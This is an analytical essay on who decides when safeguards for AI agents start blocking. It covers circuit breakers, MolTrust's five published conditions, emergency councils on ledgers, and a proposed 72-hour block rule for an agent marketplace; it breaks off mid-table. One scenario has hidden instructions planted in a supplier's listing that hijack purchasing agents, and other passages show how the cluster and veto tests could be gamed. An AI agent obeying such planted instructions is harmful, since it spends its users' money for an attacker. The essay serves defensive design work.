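On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A year later, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which stop trading when an index falls by a fixed amount. The current version compares the S&P 500, a broader index, with the previous day's close. China introduced its own in January 2016, using an index of 300 companies.

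| Fall since the previous close | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No halt | 15-minute halt |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Market closes for the day |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Already closed |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Already closed |

In the last 35 minutes of the American trading day, only the 20% threshold applies.

The American thresholds got their first real use in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days (the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th) during the pandemic sell-off, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On the 16th, the index fell 7% almost as soon as the market opened and finished down 12%, just short of a second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and recommended keeping the thresholds. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but no official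 had to decide in the middle of a panic whether to stop trading, and no bank could lobby one to delay a halt.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January, the index fell 5% soon after lunch, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within ten minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, both halts came within half an hour of the opening, so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening.

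The commission blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt approaching sell early to avoid being locked in. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew the second was close. Prices were already falling for other reasons, and it is hard to say how much the breaker added to the fall.

Thresholds also go out of date. The 1988 rule set its thresholds in Dow points, and the first, 250 points, was then a fall of about 12%. By October 1997, the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. On 27 October the market closed early after falling about 7%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

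Circuit breakers replace a decision-maker only in deciding when to stop trading on a particular day. Exchanges and regulators still chose the index and the thresholds, and in China the regulator switched the rule off.

### Five conditions for a network of agents

MolTrust, the Zurich company whose evaluator issues signed verdicts in advisory mode, has designed something similar for AI safeguards. In version 0.9 of its technical specification, from June 2026, the company says that turning on blocking means deciding who may "flip the enforce switch". To avoid depending on any single person, ledger or running service, it requires five conditions about the relying parties to hold at once.

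| Condition | Test network | Production network |
|---|---|---|
| Time since publication, with no valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Qualified relying parties | At least 11 | At least 101 |
| Independent clusters of relying parties | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Largest share of voting weight for one party | 10% | 10% |
| Largest share of voting weight for one cluster | A cap of 34% or higher | A cap of 33% |

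The test values only demonstrate the mechanism. The production network has 101 parties, more than twice the number of companies on the marketplace. If the marketplace copied the design, it would have to choose its own thresholds.

A headcount alone would be easy to cheat, because one company could register 101 accounts, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. To satisfy all five conditions, the attacker's accounts would also have to pass a filter against fake identities, fall into several clusters, stay below both caps and go unchallenged for a month.

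In the filter Kroehl describes, both sides sign the record of a transaction, so an attacker has to control two keys to fake one. An agent's trust score drops if its endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. A violation stays linked to the company behind the agent, even if the company re-registers the agent under another name.

Endorsements also determine the clusters. For each pair of relying parties, the procedure divides the number of endorsers they share by the number of distinct endorsers across both. If the result is at least 0.8, the two belong to the same cluster, regardless of how they describe themselves.

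Anyone who wants to know whether the conditions hold follows a fixed procedure:

1. Read the anchor from a ledger. It contains a fingerprint of the data, the address of the data and the time of anchoring.
2. Download the data and check that they match the fingerprint.
3. Collect the vetoes, ignoring any from parties that fail the filter.
4. List the relying parties that are active, have the minimum trust score and pass the filter.
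5. Group them into clusters and add up their voting weights.
6. Test the five conditions. The answer is yes only if all five hold.

The 31 days are a timelock, which gives people time to examine the data and object before anything changes.

Even a yes would not have started blocking when MolTrust published this design, because the company still had to pass two gates. The first requires it to fix the thresholds and anchor them without relying on a single ledger, and it had chosen the numbers but not finished the anchoring. The second requires a registry that gives each relying party a cryptographic identity and a cluster, a way to mark in an authorisation that blocking is on, and anchoring on several ledgers. The specification lists these requirements as still open. Version 0.10 replaced version 0.9 in October, but MolTrust's *Publications* describes the addition as a feature for tracing leaked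 credentials, which is unrelated to turning on blocking.

### The measurer becomes the authority

Suppose a published rule lets the safeguard move from advising to blocking only when there are more than 100 relying parties, and only the registry can count them. The registry would then control the switch, even though the rule appears to. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem, after oracles, services that supply programs on a ledger with facts from outside it.

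Kroehl proposes publishing the data so that nobody has to accept the registry's count. A relying party, a regulator or a sceptic can run the procedure and compare results. In a blog post, he likens this to video replay in sport, which lets people who weren't at the match check the referee's call, though the referee can still be wrong.

Kroehl also compares it to an optimistic rollup, a service that processes transactions away from a main ledger and posts the results there for others to recompute and challenge. The comparison holds for the arithmetic, because anyone can show the error if the registry lists 33 of 101 equally weighted parties as 30% of the weight.

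But a rollup starts from transactions its users have signed, while the five conditions start from claims about companies, which can be wrong. If the data listed a company that had stopped trading, or omitted one that joined last month and would have broken a cap, everyone who ran the procedure would get the same wrong answer.

In the first stage of Kroehl's plan, "anyone" is also limited to those who have signed a data-processing agreement, because the relying parties' identities are kept in a restricted store. Later, he would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Such a proof would protect the relying parties' privacy, but it would not show whether the registry had invented any of them.

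Outsiders also lack some inputs. The procedure needs a minimum trust score, which the published table of thresholds omits. It also needs a formula for voting weights, which the paper leaves to a separate document that MolTrust describes as internal. A verifier who takes the weights from the registry's data has to trust the registry for the numbers that both caps depend on.

An anchor can be valid even when the file behind it is wrong. MolTrust's *Publication Integrity* reports that in April 2026 the company anchored a file that was labelled version 0.8 of its whitepaper but contained version 0.7, a mistake it corrected in May. The company also failed to keep the original file behind another anchor, so only a reader who had saved a copy could match it to the fingerprint. Both mistakes were minor, and the company disclosed them itself, but a registry that tracks the status of 101 companies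 would have many more chances to make one.

Similar designs openly include a decision-maker. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) describes a network for finding and identifying agents, in which a service may operate only if a governance layer lists it as active and a central "root" service has issued it a valid credential. Publishing these conditions lets people check whether a service qualifies, but the governance layer and the root still decide which services do.

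The web standards that MolTrust builds on also leave open who should be trusted. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the World Wide Web Consortium's credential specifications leave each application to determine whose credentials to accept and where trust originates. In the European Union's digital identity system, trust starts from official lists, which people can find through infrastructure that the European Commission maintains. MolTrust has no such public body behind its registry, so its own filter and trust scores determine who is trusted.

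### From enforcement to evidence

The five conditions were called the Combined Enforcement Protocol in the specification but became the Combined Evidence Protocol in Kroehl's paper of 14 June. The paper came only about eight days after the specification, based on the block numbers in MolTrust's integrity records.

The conditions and thresholds stayed almost the same, but their purpose changed. Under the specification, meeting the conditions and passing the gates would let the evaluator move from advisory to blocking mode. In the paper, meeting them produces evidence that operators have followed a voluntary convention, and each relying party decides what to do with an agent's action. Kroehl changed the second gate accordingly, replacing the "enforce state" in each authorisation with a signal showing the convention's status.

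The retreat makes sense because forty companies that never agreed to a blocking rule could fairly object if an outsider's formula started blocking their orders. It also keeps MolTrust away from the legal duties of a company that deploys AI, which Kroehl says rest with the relying party.

But if the five conditions only produce evidence, they give no new answer to the question in the specification, and somebody still has to set the marketplace's gateway to "block". In MolTrust's diagram of how a payment or ordering service would install its check, a failed request is "blocked or logged", and MolTrust recommends refusing high-risk requests by default. The service chooses whether to block or log, as it would without the five conditions.

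Kroehl's later draft, *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), goes further by requiring the system that receives an agent's request to evaluate the authorisation and deny anything outside it. Kroehl submitted the draft to the internet's main standards body in September, but anyone may submit one, and it has no standing as a standard.

The evidence that the five conditions would work is thin. Kroehl runs the company behind the protocol, and the company charges $99 a month for 10,000 credits, according to a MolTrust price list. It has a commercial reason to want a high count of relying parties, because more of them would mean more potential customers. Its registry held only dozens of agents, too few to show how the filter would cope with a determined attacker. Outside software can read MolTrust's signed files, but nobody outside the company appears to have published an assessment of the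 five conditions.

Kroehl says that the filter's settings suit a small registry and that nobody has tested them under attack. He invites others to examine the thresholds.

### Companies that only look independent

The specification claims that combining five thresholds prevents the manipulation that is possible with one. The blog post claims only that satisfying all five is expensive, which is easier to defend. The expense depends mostly on the clusters, because an attacker with real companies doesn't need fake identities.

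Suppose one parent company owns two subsidiaries on the network, and each has ten endorsers. If they share nine of their eleven distinct endorsers, or 0.82, the procedure puts them in one cluster. If each then replaces the same shared endorser with one of its own, they share eight of twelve, or 0.67, and count as independent even though the parent still controls both.

The parent would have to repeat this for every pair of subsidiaries, and each subsidiary would have to pass the filter and reach the minimum trust score. A large corporate group that already trades under many names may be able to do this mostly by choosing whom to ask for endorsements. If separate companies agreed to act together, the endorsements would not show it.

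Conversely, two honest rival manufacturers that buy from the same suppliers may have nearly the same endorsers, so the procedure would treat them as one cluster.

An outsider could exploit this to stop the signal. Suppose two clusters each have 20% of the weight, and their closest members share eight of their ten endorsers. A new company then joins with endorsers chosen so that it shares nine with each of those members. It belongs in both clusters, so they merge into one with at least 40% of the weight, however little the newcomer has. That exceeds the 33% cap, so the conditions fail.

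MolTrust could make both tricks harder by checking ownership records, contracts and payment flows as well as endorsements, but someone would then have to interpret the records. Kroehl acknowledges a related limit in the September draft. None of its rules can determine whether two identifiers refer to the same company, so whoever deploys the system has to publish a table that supplies the answer.

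A separate draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes a verifier that reports evidence about how a party was selected. The verifier never returns "independent", because that is a judgement about governance and trust. MolTrust's procedure could similarly report "different endorsers" and leave people to decide whether the companies are really separate.

### Eleven parties cannot pass the test

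Arithmetic alone shows a simpler fault in the test thresholds when there are exactly 11 relying parties in three clusters, with each party capped at 10% and each cluster at 34%.

If every cluster had at least four members, there would be at least 12 parties. With 11, the smallest cluster therefore has at most three. Three parties at 10% each can hold no more than 30% of the weight, and the other two clusters can hold no more than 34% each:

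30% + 34% + 34% = 98%

The weights have to add up to 100%, so the five conditions cannot all hold.

MolTrust says that both sets of thresholds can be satisfied, because the cap for each cluster is at least one divided by the number of clusters. With three clusters, for example, the 34% cap is above the required 33.3%. That condition is necessary, but it doesn't account for the limit on each party or the fact that companies can only be counted in whole numbers.

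Several small changes would make the test possible to pass. With a twelfth party, three clusters of four could each hold a third of the weight. With a fourth cluster, the 11 parties could split 3, 3, 3 and 2. Raising the cluster cap to 35% would work only if the smallest cluster held exactly 30%. If all 11 parties had equal weight, the cap would have to be at least 36.4% to allow a cluster of four. The table does allow caps above 34%, and 11 is a minimum, so MolTrust could still run its demonstration. But the smallest network that the table seems to allow could never pass at the lowest cap.

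The production thresholds don't have this fault, though they permit more concentration than "101 parties" suggests. Ten companies with 9.9% each would hold 99% of the weight, leaving 1% for the other 91 parties. This would meet both caps if the ten were spread over four clusters, with no more than three in each. Whether weights could be this unequal depends on the internal formula.

MolTrust explains the step from three clusters to four with a result from distributed computing that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty. By that rule, four clusters could tolerate one captured by an attacker. The specification calls this true fault tolerance, while the paper calls it a heuristic. The paper's more cautious description is right, because the result applies to computers that exchange messages and settle on an answer, and the clusters do neither. A captured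 cluster could block the whole signal by itself, because one veto is enough.

### One veto stops everything

The first condition fails if the data contains even one valid veto. A party that casts a veto has to pass the filter against fake identities, but it doesn't have to be active, have the minimum trust score, or give a reason. The procedure has no step for rejecting a veto or letting one expire.

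If each of 101 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one veto would be about 64%. For the 11 parties on the test network it would be about 10%, so a successful test would be little evidence that the production network could ever reach approval. An operator that profits from advisory mode could prevent approval just by registering and objecting, without corrupting anybody.

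An easy veto makes sense if the main danger is a captured network that starts refusing everyone's orders. The safeguard stays in advisory mode after a veto, so a mistaken veto leaves things as they were. But an easy veto can also leave harmful actions unblocked, as a high threshold for key holders can. MolTrust could require objections from two different clusters, or let a veto lapse after a month unless other parties supported it.

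The procedure also makes it hard to add a veto after the file is anchored. It reads vetoes from the same file as everything else, and the anchored fingerprint fixes that file's contents, so a company that objects on day 10 is too late to be included. Someone would have to publish a new file with a new anchor, which may restart the 31-day clock, and they could leave the veto out. A separate public list where any qualified party could add an objection would solve this.

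Bitcoin's users faced a similar obstacle in 2017. A change to the ledger's rules, called SegWit, was to take effect once 95% of the blocks in a two-week period carried a signal of support from their producers. Support stayed below half for months. In July, supporters used new software with an 80% threshold to get the change adopted, and SegWit took effect in August. The published condition had given a small group the power to block the change, and the other users ended up replacing that condition.

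### What the five conditions don't measure

A market circuit breaker measures the fall in prices it responds to, but none of MolTrust's five conditions measures how often the evaluator is right. A network could have 101 independent companies, no dominant cluster and no vetoes, and still rely on an evaluator that is wrong in nine of every ten denials. The conditions offer some protection against one company taking control of the decision to turn on blocking, but they provide no evidence that blocking would do more good than harm.

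The marketplace could add a sixth condition, such as a false-alarm rate below 1% over the past 30 days. For the spending cap, other companies could come close to recomputing that rate themselves, because a denial is wrong if the manufacturer had already signed a higher limit. For a rule against "unusual" orders, a person would have to judge which denials were mistakes, and that person would be the oracle. Several reviewers could label the same random sample and publish their answers. This would make errors easier to spot, but the result would still depend on whom the marketplace chose as reviewers.

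Published conditions are generally limited in how far they can replace a decision-maker. Deciding whether a safeguard is ready to block often takes a great deal of judgement, whereas the facts that outsiders can most easily recompute, such as a price, a date or a number of accounts, take little.

The conditions also leave out people who are not registered. The IETF draft gives the example of Alice, whose account is suspended by a platform's agent. The authorisation and receipt are both valid, but Alice is not the agent's owner, its approver or a relying party. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list would not count towards the 101 either, and could not cast a veto. MolTrust could let a consumer group register as a relying party, but the group would be one of 101, and its only influence would be its veto.

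Publishing the date when blocking starts lets honest companies correct their out-of-date spending limits during the 31 days beforehand, as American agencies fixed their email settings before their deadline. It also lets a company whose agent breaks the rules rush its forbidden orders through while the safeguard is still advisory, much as Chinese investors sold before the halt.

Someone still has to act when the published conditions are met. The specification calls activation "a deliberate, separate step", so even if all five conditions held and both gates were open, MolTrust's staff would have to turn on the enforcement code. They would also declare the gates open. If the company's founder had left or no longer wanted blocking, the published conditions would show everyone that blocking was due but would not give anyone else the means to start it.

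### If a condition stops holding

The specification describes a change from advisory to blocking mode but sets no rule for changing back, even though the facts behind the conditions change constantly and the procedure produces a new result whenever someone publishes new data.

Suppose 104 parties have equal weight and the largest cluster has 34 of them, or 32.7%. Then a company in another cluster closes. The remaining 103 parties are still well above the minimum, but the largest cluster now has 33.01% of the weight and exceeds its cap, even though nobody joined it or did anything wrong. If the mode followed the conditions automatically, the safeguard would stop blocking for the whole network because one company had gone out of business.

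An automatic return to advisory mode would also give large members bargaining power. A company whose departure would break a condition could threaten to leave unless its own agents were given exemptions.

The opposite approach is to ignore the conditions once the network has met them. SegWit worked this way, because the change became permanent once enough blocks had signalled support, even if support later fell. That prevents sudden reversals, but a company could buy half the network a year later and the safeguard would keep blocking even though the conditions no longer held. Circuit breakers avoid the problem because each halt ends after 15 minutes or at the end of the day. Having to requalify every 15 minutes would make a safeguard useless, but a yearly check might be practical.

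The marketplace could use separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If it copied the production numbers, blocking might begin at 101 parties and a cluster share of 33%, and end only if the count fell below 90 or the share rose above 40% for 30 days in a row. One closure would then not end the blocking, but a takeover of the network would, within about a month. MolTrust's first gate requires the company to anchor its thresholds before it starts counting, so the stopping thresholds should be in the same file. Otherwise somebody will have to choose them later, when the companies already know who would gain.

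## How should emergencies, reversals and appeals be handled?

Slow procedures, such as MolTrust's 31-day objection period, protect against hasty or corrupt decisions, but they give a hijacked agent more time to act. Under Kroehl's sample terms, one agent could spend $5 million an hour for twelve hours a day. If the marketplace had to wait 48 hours before a rule could start blocking, that agent could spend $120 million if nobody else stopped it.

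Consulting openly on an emergency fix can invite an attack. An attacker could have drained Shutter DAO's treasury of more than $3 million by buying about $100,000 worth of voting tokens, because proposals took effect as soon as they passed. The security firm that found this weakness kept the details private until members were voting on a fix. An attack proposed after that would have needed three days of voting, and the firm expected the fix to be in place by then.

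People with emergency powers are slow too. Two key holders who have to read the evidence and sign an instruction might take twenty minutes, during which the agent could spend about $1.7 million. Only a blocking rule that is already in force can stop the first few orders. For example, the marketplace could limit what an agent may spend in ten minutes and pause any agent that reaches the limit until a person has reviewed the case.

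### Should blocking be easier to turn on than off?

A company usually complains within the hour if its order is wrongly refused, and most delayed orders can still go through later. It may not notice that its agent has been hijacked until the invoices arrive, and stolen money is often never recovered. These differences favour requiring fewer people to approve turning blocking on than turning it off.

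The longer an emergency block lasts, the more likely the alarm must be real to justify it. Suppose blocking would cost the marketplace's companies $200,000 in wrongly refused orders over 72 hours, and a real attack would take $5 million. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by $5 million, exceeds the cost of the refusals. For a 72-hour block, the chance has to be more than 4%. For a 14-day block, the refusals would cost about $933,000, so the chance has to be at least 19%. After 75 days, they would cost $5 million, as much as the attack.

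Two people with a plausible suspicion can reasonably authorize the 72-hour block. The 14-day block requires better evidence and more people to check it. A single alarm can't justify permanent blocking, which must depend on the rule's error rates in ordinary use.

This reasoning assumes that a refusal costs little besides money. In the Philadelphia warfarin trial, a block delayed treatment that four patients needed. Refusing a payment can also do harm that a later payment won't repair, such as when it leaves a factory uninsured on the night of a fire. Where a refusal could do this kind of harm, a hospital or company might reverse the asymmetry. For example, one doctor could suspend a block for one patient, but only a committee could extend the block to another drug.

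Since October 2024, British law has let payment firms hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The firm generally has to tell the customer why, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

Making blocks easy to start and hard to end also lets temporary blocks pile up, because two worried people can start one but ending it takes a large majority. Automatic expiry mostly solves this by ending each block unless enough people want to keep it.

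### Rome's dictators and Ackerman's escalator

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about how to give somebody emergency powers without making the emergency permanent. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) starts with the Roman Republic, where the Senate could respond to a crisis by asking the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and could not renew his term. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and Ackerman says none broke the time limit.

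The dictator's time limit held only while other Romans could enforce it. After winning a civil war, Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC without a fixed term. Julius Caesar also won a civil war and became dictator for life in 44 BC.

The marketplace could borrow the separation of roles. The holders who declare an emergency should be able to activate only rules that someone else has already written and published. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite for a trading platform. Other agents report suspicious activity, but a single AI governance agent judges the reports and can freeze tokens. This arrangement would be fast, but anyone who corrupted that agent could invent an emergency and act on it.

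Ackerman thinks the Roman system would not suit a modern democracy, which should not replace an experienced leader in the middle of a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed making an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature considered the matter. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months, and each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. After roughly half a year, 21 members of a 100-member senate could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

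Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". Leaders who know they will soon need their opponents' votes have a reason to use their powers carefully. They also have a reason to hide mistakes, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document.

Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, two legal scholars whom Ackerman discusses, prefer to keep emergency powers out of the law. Officials facing a catastrophe would break the law openly and then ask the public to approve their actions. This would avoid precedents that outlive the crisis. Ackerman replies that officials who take pride in lawlessness may stir up panic to prolong it.

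On the marketplace, Gross and Tushnet's approach would let an engineer shut the system down without authority and explain later. The engineer might be right, but a gateway that accepts an unauthorised instruction from an engineer will also accept one from an intruder. This objection is therefore weaker for software than for governments.

*The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004) objects that Ackerman's plan would let the government detain people during an emergency without the evidence it normally needs. A well-designed vote doesn't make that fair to an innocent detainee. A marketplace would do something similar, though far less serious, if it blocked every agent running on one developer's model because two had been hijacked. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) rejects the idea that emergencies need a separate constitution.

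The escalator also raises the required vote as time passes, whether or not the danger has eased. If an attack continues for eight months, the evidence that it is real gets stronger while the vote to keep resisting it gets harder to win. Ackerman accepts that his plan suits occasional attacks better than continuous ones, and he wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact percentages. To deal with this, a safeguard's holders could move a long-running block to the permanent procedure, where they would have to show that the rule works.

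### Four emergency brakes on ledgers

Several organisations that run on ledgers have built or proposed emergency powers, and their records are unusually public.

| Design | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, from July 2026 | 5 of 8 members | Cancel a proposal that has passed but not taken effect | Anyone can end the power after two years |
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 members | Change any software at once | Token holders can vote to reduce or remove the power |
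| Cosmos, 2019 draft | An elected group | Disable one type of transaction | A proposal to disband the group suspends its power |
| Shutter proposal | 5 of 8 members | Veto any proposal before it takes effect | Token holders can vote to remove the council |

ENS runs a naming system on Ethereum. Proposals that win a vote wait two days before they take effect, and its Security Council can cancel them during that time. The council can't propose anything or move money. In the software that runs the waiting period, permission to cancel proposals includes permission to add them, so the designers gave that permission to a small program that can only cancel, and let the council control the program.

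ENS (2026) also lists the conditions for a cancellation, such as bought or borrowed votes, and unpopularity is not enough. The attacks it cites as reasons to have a council all hit other organisations. In the worst, in 2022, an attacker borrowed enough voting power to take about $77 million from users of the Beanstalk project.

The council has a two-year limit partly to protect against a takeover. According to alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, someone who took over the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. After two years, anyone can trigger the council's removal.

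The expiry date on the ENS security council's power gave one person a great deal of influence in 2026. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that a renewal failed in June after ENS's co-founder, Nick Johnson, voted against it. He controlled about half of the delegated voting power, and he said he supported a renewal but not with those members. He then filed the proposal to install a new council, on which he has a seat. Token holders approved it days before the old council's power expired on 24 July. An expiry date protects against a captured council, but it also lets anyone who can block the renewal bargain over the next council's members.

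Arbitrum is a ledger that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. Nine of the twelve members of its Security Council used to be able to make an emergency change immediately, while seven could make an ordinary change after a delay of about two weeks. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) explains that this failed because the nine members who were supposed to stop a bad change by seven came from the same twelve people. If seven members agreed on a harmful change, only five were left to stop it, not the nine needed.

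In June 2024, Arbitrum DAO's token holders raised the threshold for ordinary changes to nine signatures. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, emergency changes need the same number, so the two now differ only in the delay. The council may skip the delay only in a true security emergency, and must publish a full report afterwards.

The council used its emergency power in April 2026, after a thief took about $292 million from the project Kelp DAO. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council temporarily changed a program on Ethereum so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. The transaction moved 30,766 ether to an address from which only a further governance action could release it, and the council then restored the original program. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put the value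 at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the amount stolen. The freeze came on Monday night, after a weekend theft, so even a late emergency action can recover funds the thief has left behind.

Forum members mostly praised the result, but several worried about the method. The council had shown that it could act as any user, and members asked it to publish the conditions under which it would do so again.

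Releasing the money took much longer than freezing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that by 8 May, 90.96% of votes favoured giving it to a recovery effort for the theft's victims. A court order had already restricted the transfer. Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the money, arguing that North Korea had stolen it. A federal judge later allowed the transfer but preserved the families' claim, according to CoinTurk's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’yi Aave’ye taşıyacak*. The council had planned for a vote, but it could not have planned for a claim by people with no connection to Arbitrum or Kelp.

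Arbitrum may have done this a second time. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports a similar freeze on 30 October, after thieves attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. However, DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* confirms that the attack took place the day before.

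Cosmos' *ADR 008* (2019), a draft for a network of ledgers, would let an elected emergency group disable one kind of transaction, such as those that delegate tokens, and leave the rest running. Turning it back on would require a software upgrade across the whole network. The draft remained a proposal, and a later Cosmos circuit breaker lets authorised accounts both block transactions and lift the block.

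Under the draft, members who suspected the group of colluding could propose to disband it, and its power would be suspended as soon as they filed the proposal. An attacker could therefore file a false accusation and exploit a flaw while nobody could stop the transactions. To deter this, the draft would make accusers put up a large sum that they lose if they acted maliciously. Appeals against a safeguard raise the same problem, because if every appeal lifted the block automatically, a hijacked agent would appeal.

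Shutter's members had to weigh the risk that a rogue council would veto every proposal against the risk that an unresponsive one would let a malicious proposal through. The alternative was to let only trusted delegates make proposals, but then one stolen key would be enough to start an attack that nobody could veto. The firm that designed the council preferred the veto, and argued that members could recover from a rogue council by acting directly from the treasury's wallet. Its plan also made the firm the only signer on the council's wallet until the eight council members had confirmed, which shows that an emergency council can start as the single point of trust it is supposed to remove.

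Practice is the usual remedy for an unresponsive council. *Security Council Members*, a list of duties for Arbitrum's council, includes being reachable in an emergency and taking part in security drills.

### A 72-hour rule for the marketplace

Suppose seven holders share emergency authority over the marketplace's safeguard. They can change the mode only of rules that the marketplace has already published.

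| Decision | Approvals | How long it lasts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start blocking | 2 of 7 | 72 hours | A signed reason |
| Extend the block | 4 of 7 | Until day 14 | Evidence sent to all seven |
| Make it permanent | 5 of 7 | Until five holders reverse it after notice | Seven days' public notice |
| Lift a temporary block | 4 of 7 | Immediate | A signed reason |
| Suspend a permanent block | 4 of 7 | 72 hours | A signed reason |

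The gateway automatically returns to its earlier mode at the expiry time in the signed instruction. Notice of a permanent block must go out by day 7, or the temporary block will lapse before the holders can vote. The same two holders can't start another block within 30 days unless a third holder signs, so they can't keep renewing their 72 hours indefinitely. A holder whose company would profit from the block doesn't count as one of the two.

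**A true alarm.** At 09:10 on a Saturday, agents from six companies start placing $240,000 orders, each below the cap, with a supplier that has only just reached the minimum trust score. The rule against "unusual" orders would deny them all, but it is still in advisory mode, so they go through. Two holders get an alert and sign at 09:31. By then, nine orders worth $2.16 million have gone through. The gateway refuses the rest.

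On Sunday, investigators find hidden instructions to AI agents in the supplier's product listing. Four holders extend the block while the six companies clean up their agents. Nobody proposes making the block permanent, because the rule still raises too many false alarms. The rule returns to advisory mode on day 14.

Suppose a steelmaker has announced a 6% price rise from Monday. Buyers stock up, and on Friday at 16:00 orders for steel parts triple. Two holders wrongly suspect a hijacking and turn on blocking for the same rule. Within half an hour, several companies complain and send the announcement. If four holders are reachable, they lift the block by early evening.

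If only three holders answer their phones, the block lasts until Monday at 16:00. Forty orders averaging $50,000 then miss the old price, which costs the buyers $3,000 each, or $120,000 in total. Requiring only three holders to lift a block would help here, but three careless or captured holders could then lift one during a real attack.

When the block ends, the gateway should request confirmation from each company before releasing its refused orders. Some buyers will have bought elsewhere, and others may not want the parts at the new price.

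An established supplier could bribe two holders to stop a new rival that is about to win its first orders. The rule treats first orders from a new supplier as unusual, so the two holders could claim to have seen signs of fraud and turn on blocking.

The other five can lift the block, because that takes four signatures. If it took six, the corrupt pair could keep the block in place for the full 72 hours. Arbitrum made this mistake when it drew both of its groups from the same people. The pair can't extend the block without two more holders, and can't turn off any rule that is already blocking. But the bribe will still work if the buyers have to choose a supplier within a day and the honest holders take two days to investigate.

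If each holder has a 5% chance of being captured in a year, as in the earlier calculations, there is about a 4.4% chance that at least two of the seven will be captured and about a 0.02% chance that at least four will be. The marketplace accepts the higher risk for the first 72 hours so that it can act quickly, so it should put most of its effort into detecting misuse during those hours. At a minimum, every emergency block should alert all seven holders and the affected companies at once.

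### What a blocked company can ask for

A company can't object to a blocked order until it knows why the order was blocked. The notice should name the rule, the blocked action, the time the block ends and the person who can review it. "Suspicious activity" is too vague to answer, so the notice should give a specific reason, such as "first order above $200,000 from a supplier less than a week old", from which the company can work out what to send.

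Explaining a block in full can also teach an attacker how to avoid the next one. Ackerman's oversight committees suggest a compromise: a reviewer sees all the evidence immediately, the company gets a summary, and the marketplace publishes the rest once it can no longer help an attacker.

The fastest remedy is an override for one action. Hospitals similarly let a doctor open a locked patient record in an emergency by giving a reason, which the hospital checks later. On the marketplace, the manufacturer's purchasing manager could release the $310,000 order in a minute or two, from a device that the purchasing agent can't control. This is reasonable if the rule protects the manufacturer's own money. If the rule protects other people, someone independent of the manufacturer should approve the override.

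Overrides also need a limit, because people in a hurry will use them routinely. The marketplace could review any rule that people override more than a fifth of the time, to find out whether the rule is wrong or its users have stopped reading the warnings.

The person who ordered a block is badly placed to review it, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary would do both. The marketplace could instead give each appeal to three of the five holders who didn't sign the block. An outside arbitrator could hear a second appeal, mainly about compensation, when speed no longer matters.

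### When must the hearing come first?

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide whether the government must hear people before it takes something from them or may do so afterwards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire. He could have a full hearing later, but argued that he should have had one first.

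The Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost, although six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments. It did so because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on, but disability benefits didn't depend on poverty. The Court also thought that decisions based on medical reports were less prone to error than decisions about a person's honesty, and Eldridge would get back pay if he won at a later hearing.

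The dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture. Back pay could not undo those losses, just as a refund can't undo the harm from a late dose of medicine.

The justices also had trouble measuring the error rate. The share of decisions reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted. The higher figure covered only people who appealed and could overstate the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A marketplace that measured errors only by successful appeals would have the same problem, which is another reason to check refusals at random.

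The constitutional rule binds governments, so it could apply to an order like the Commerce Department's in June but not to a private marketplace. The marketplace could still write the test into its terms:

| Proposed block | Possible loss from a wrong refusal | Would a hearing catch mistakes? | Cost of waiting | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
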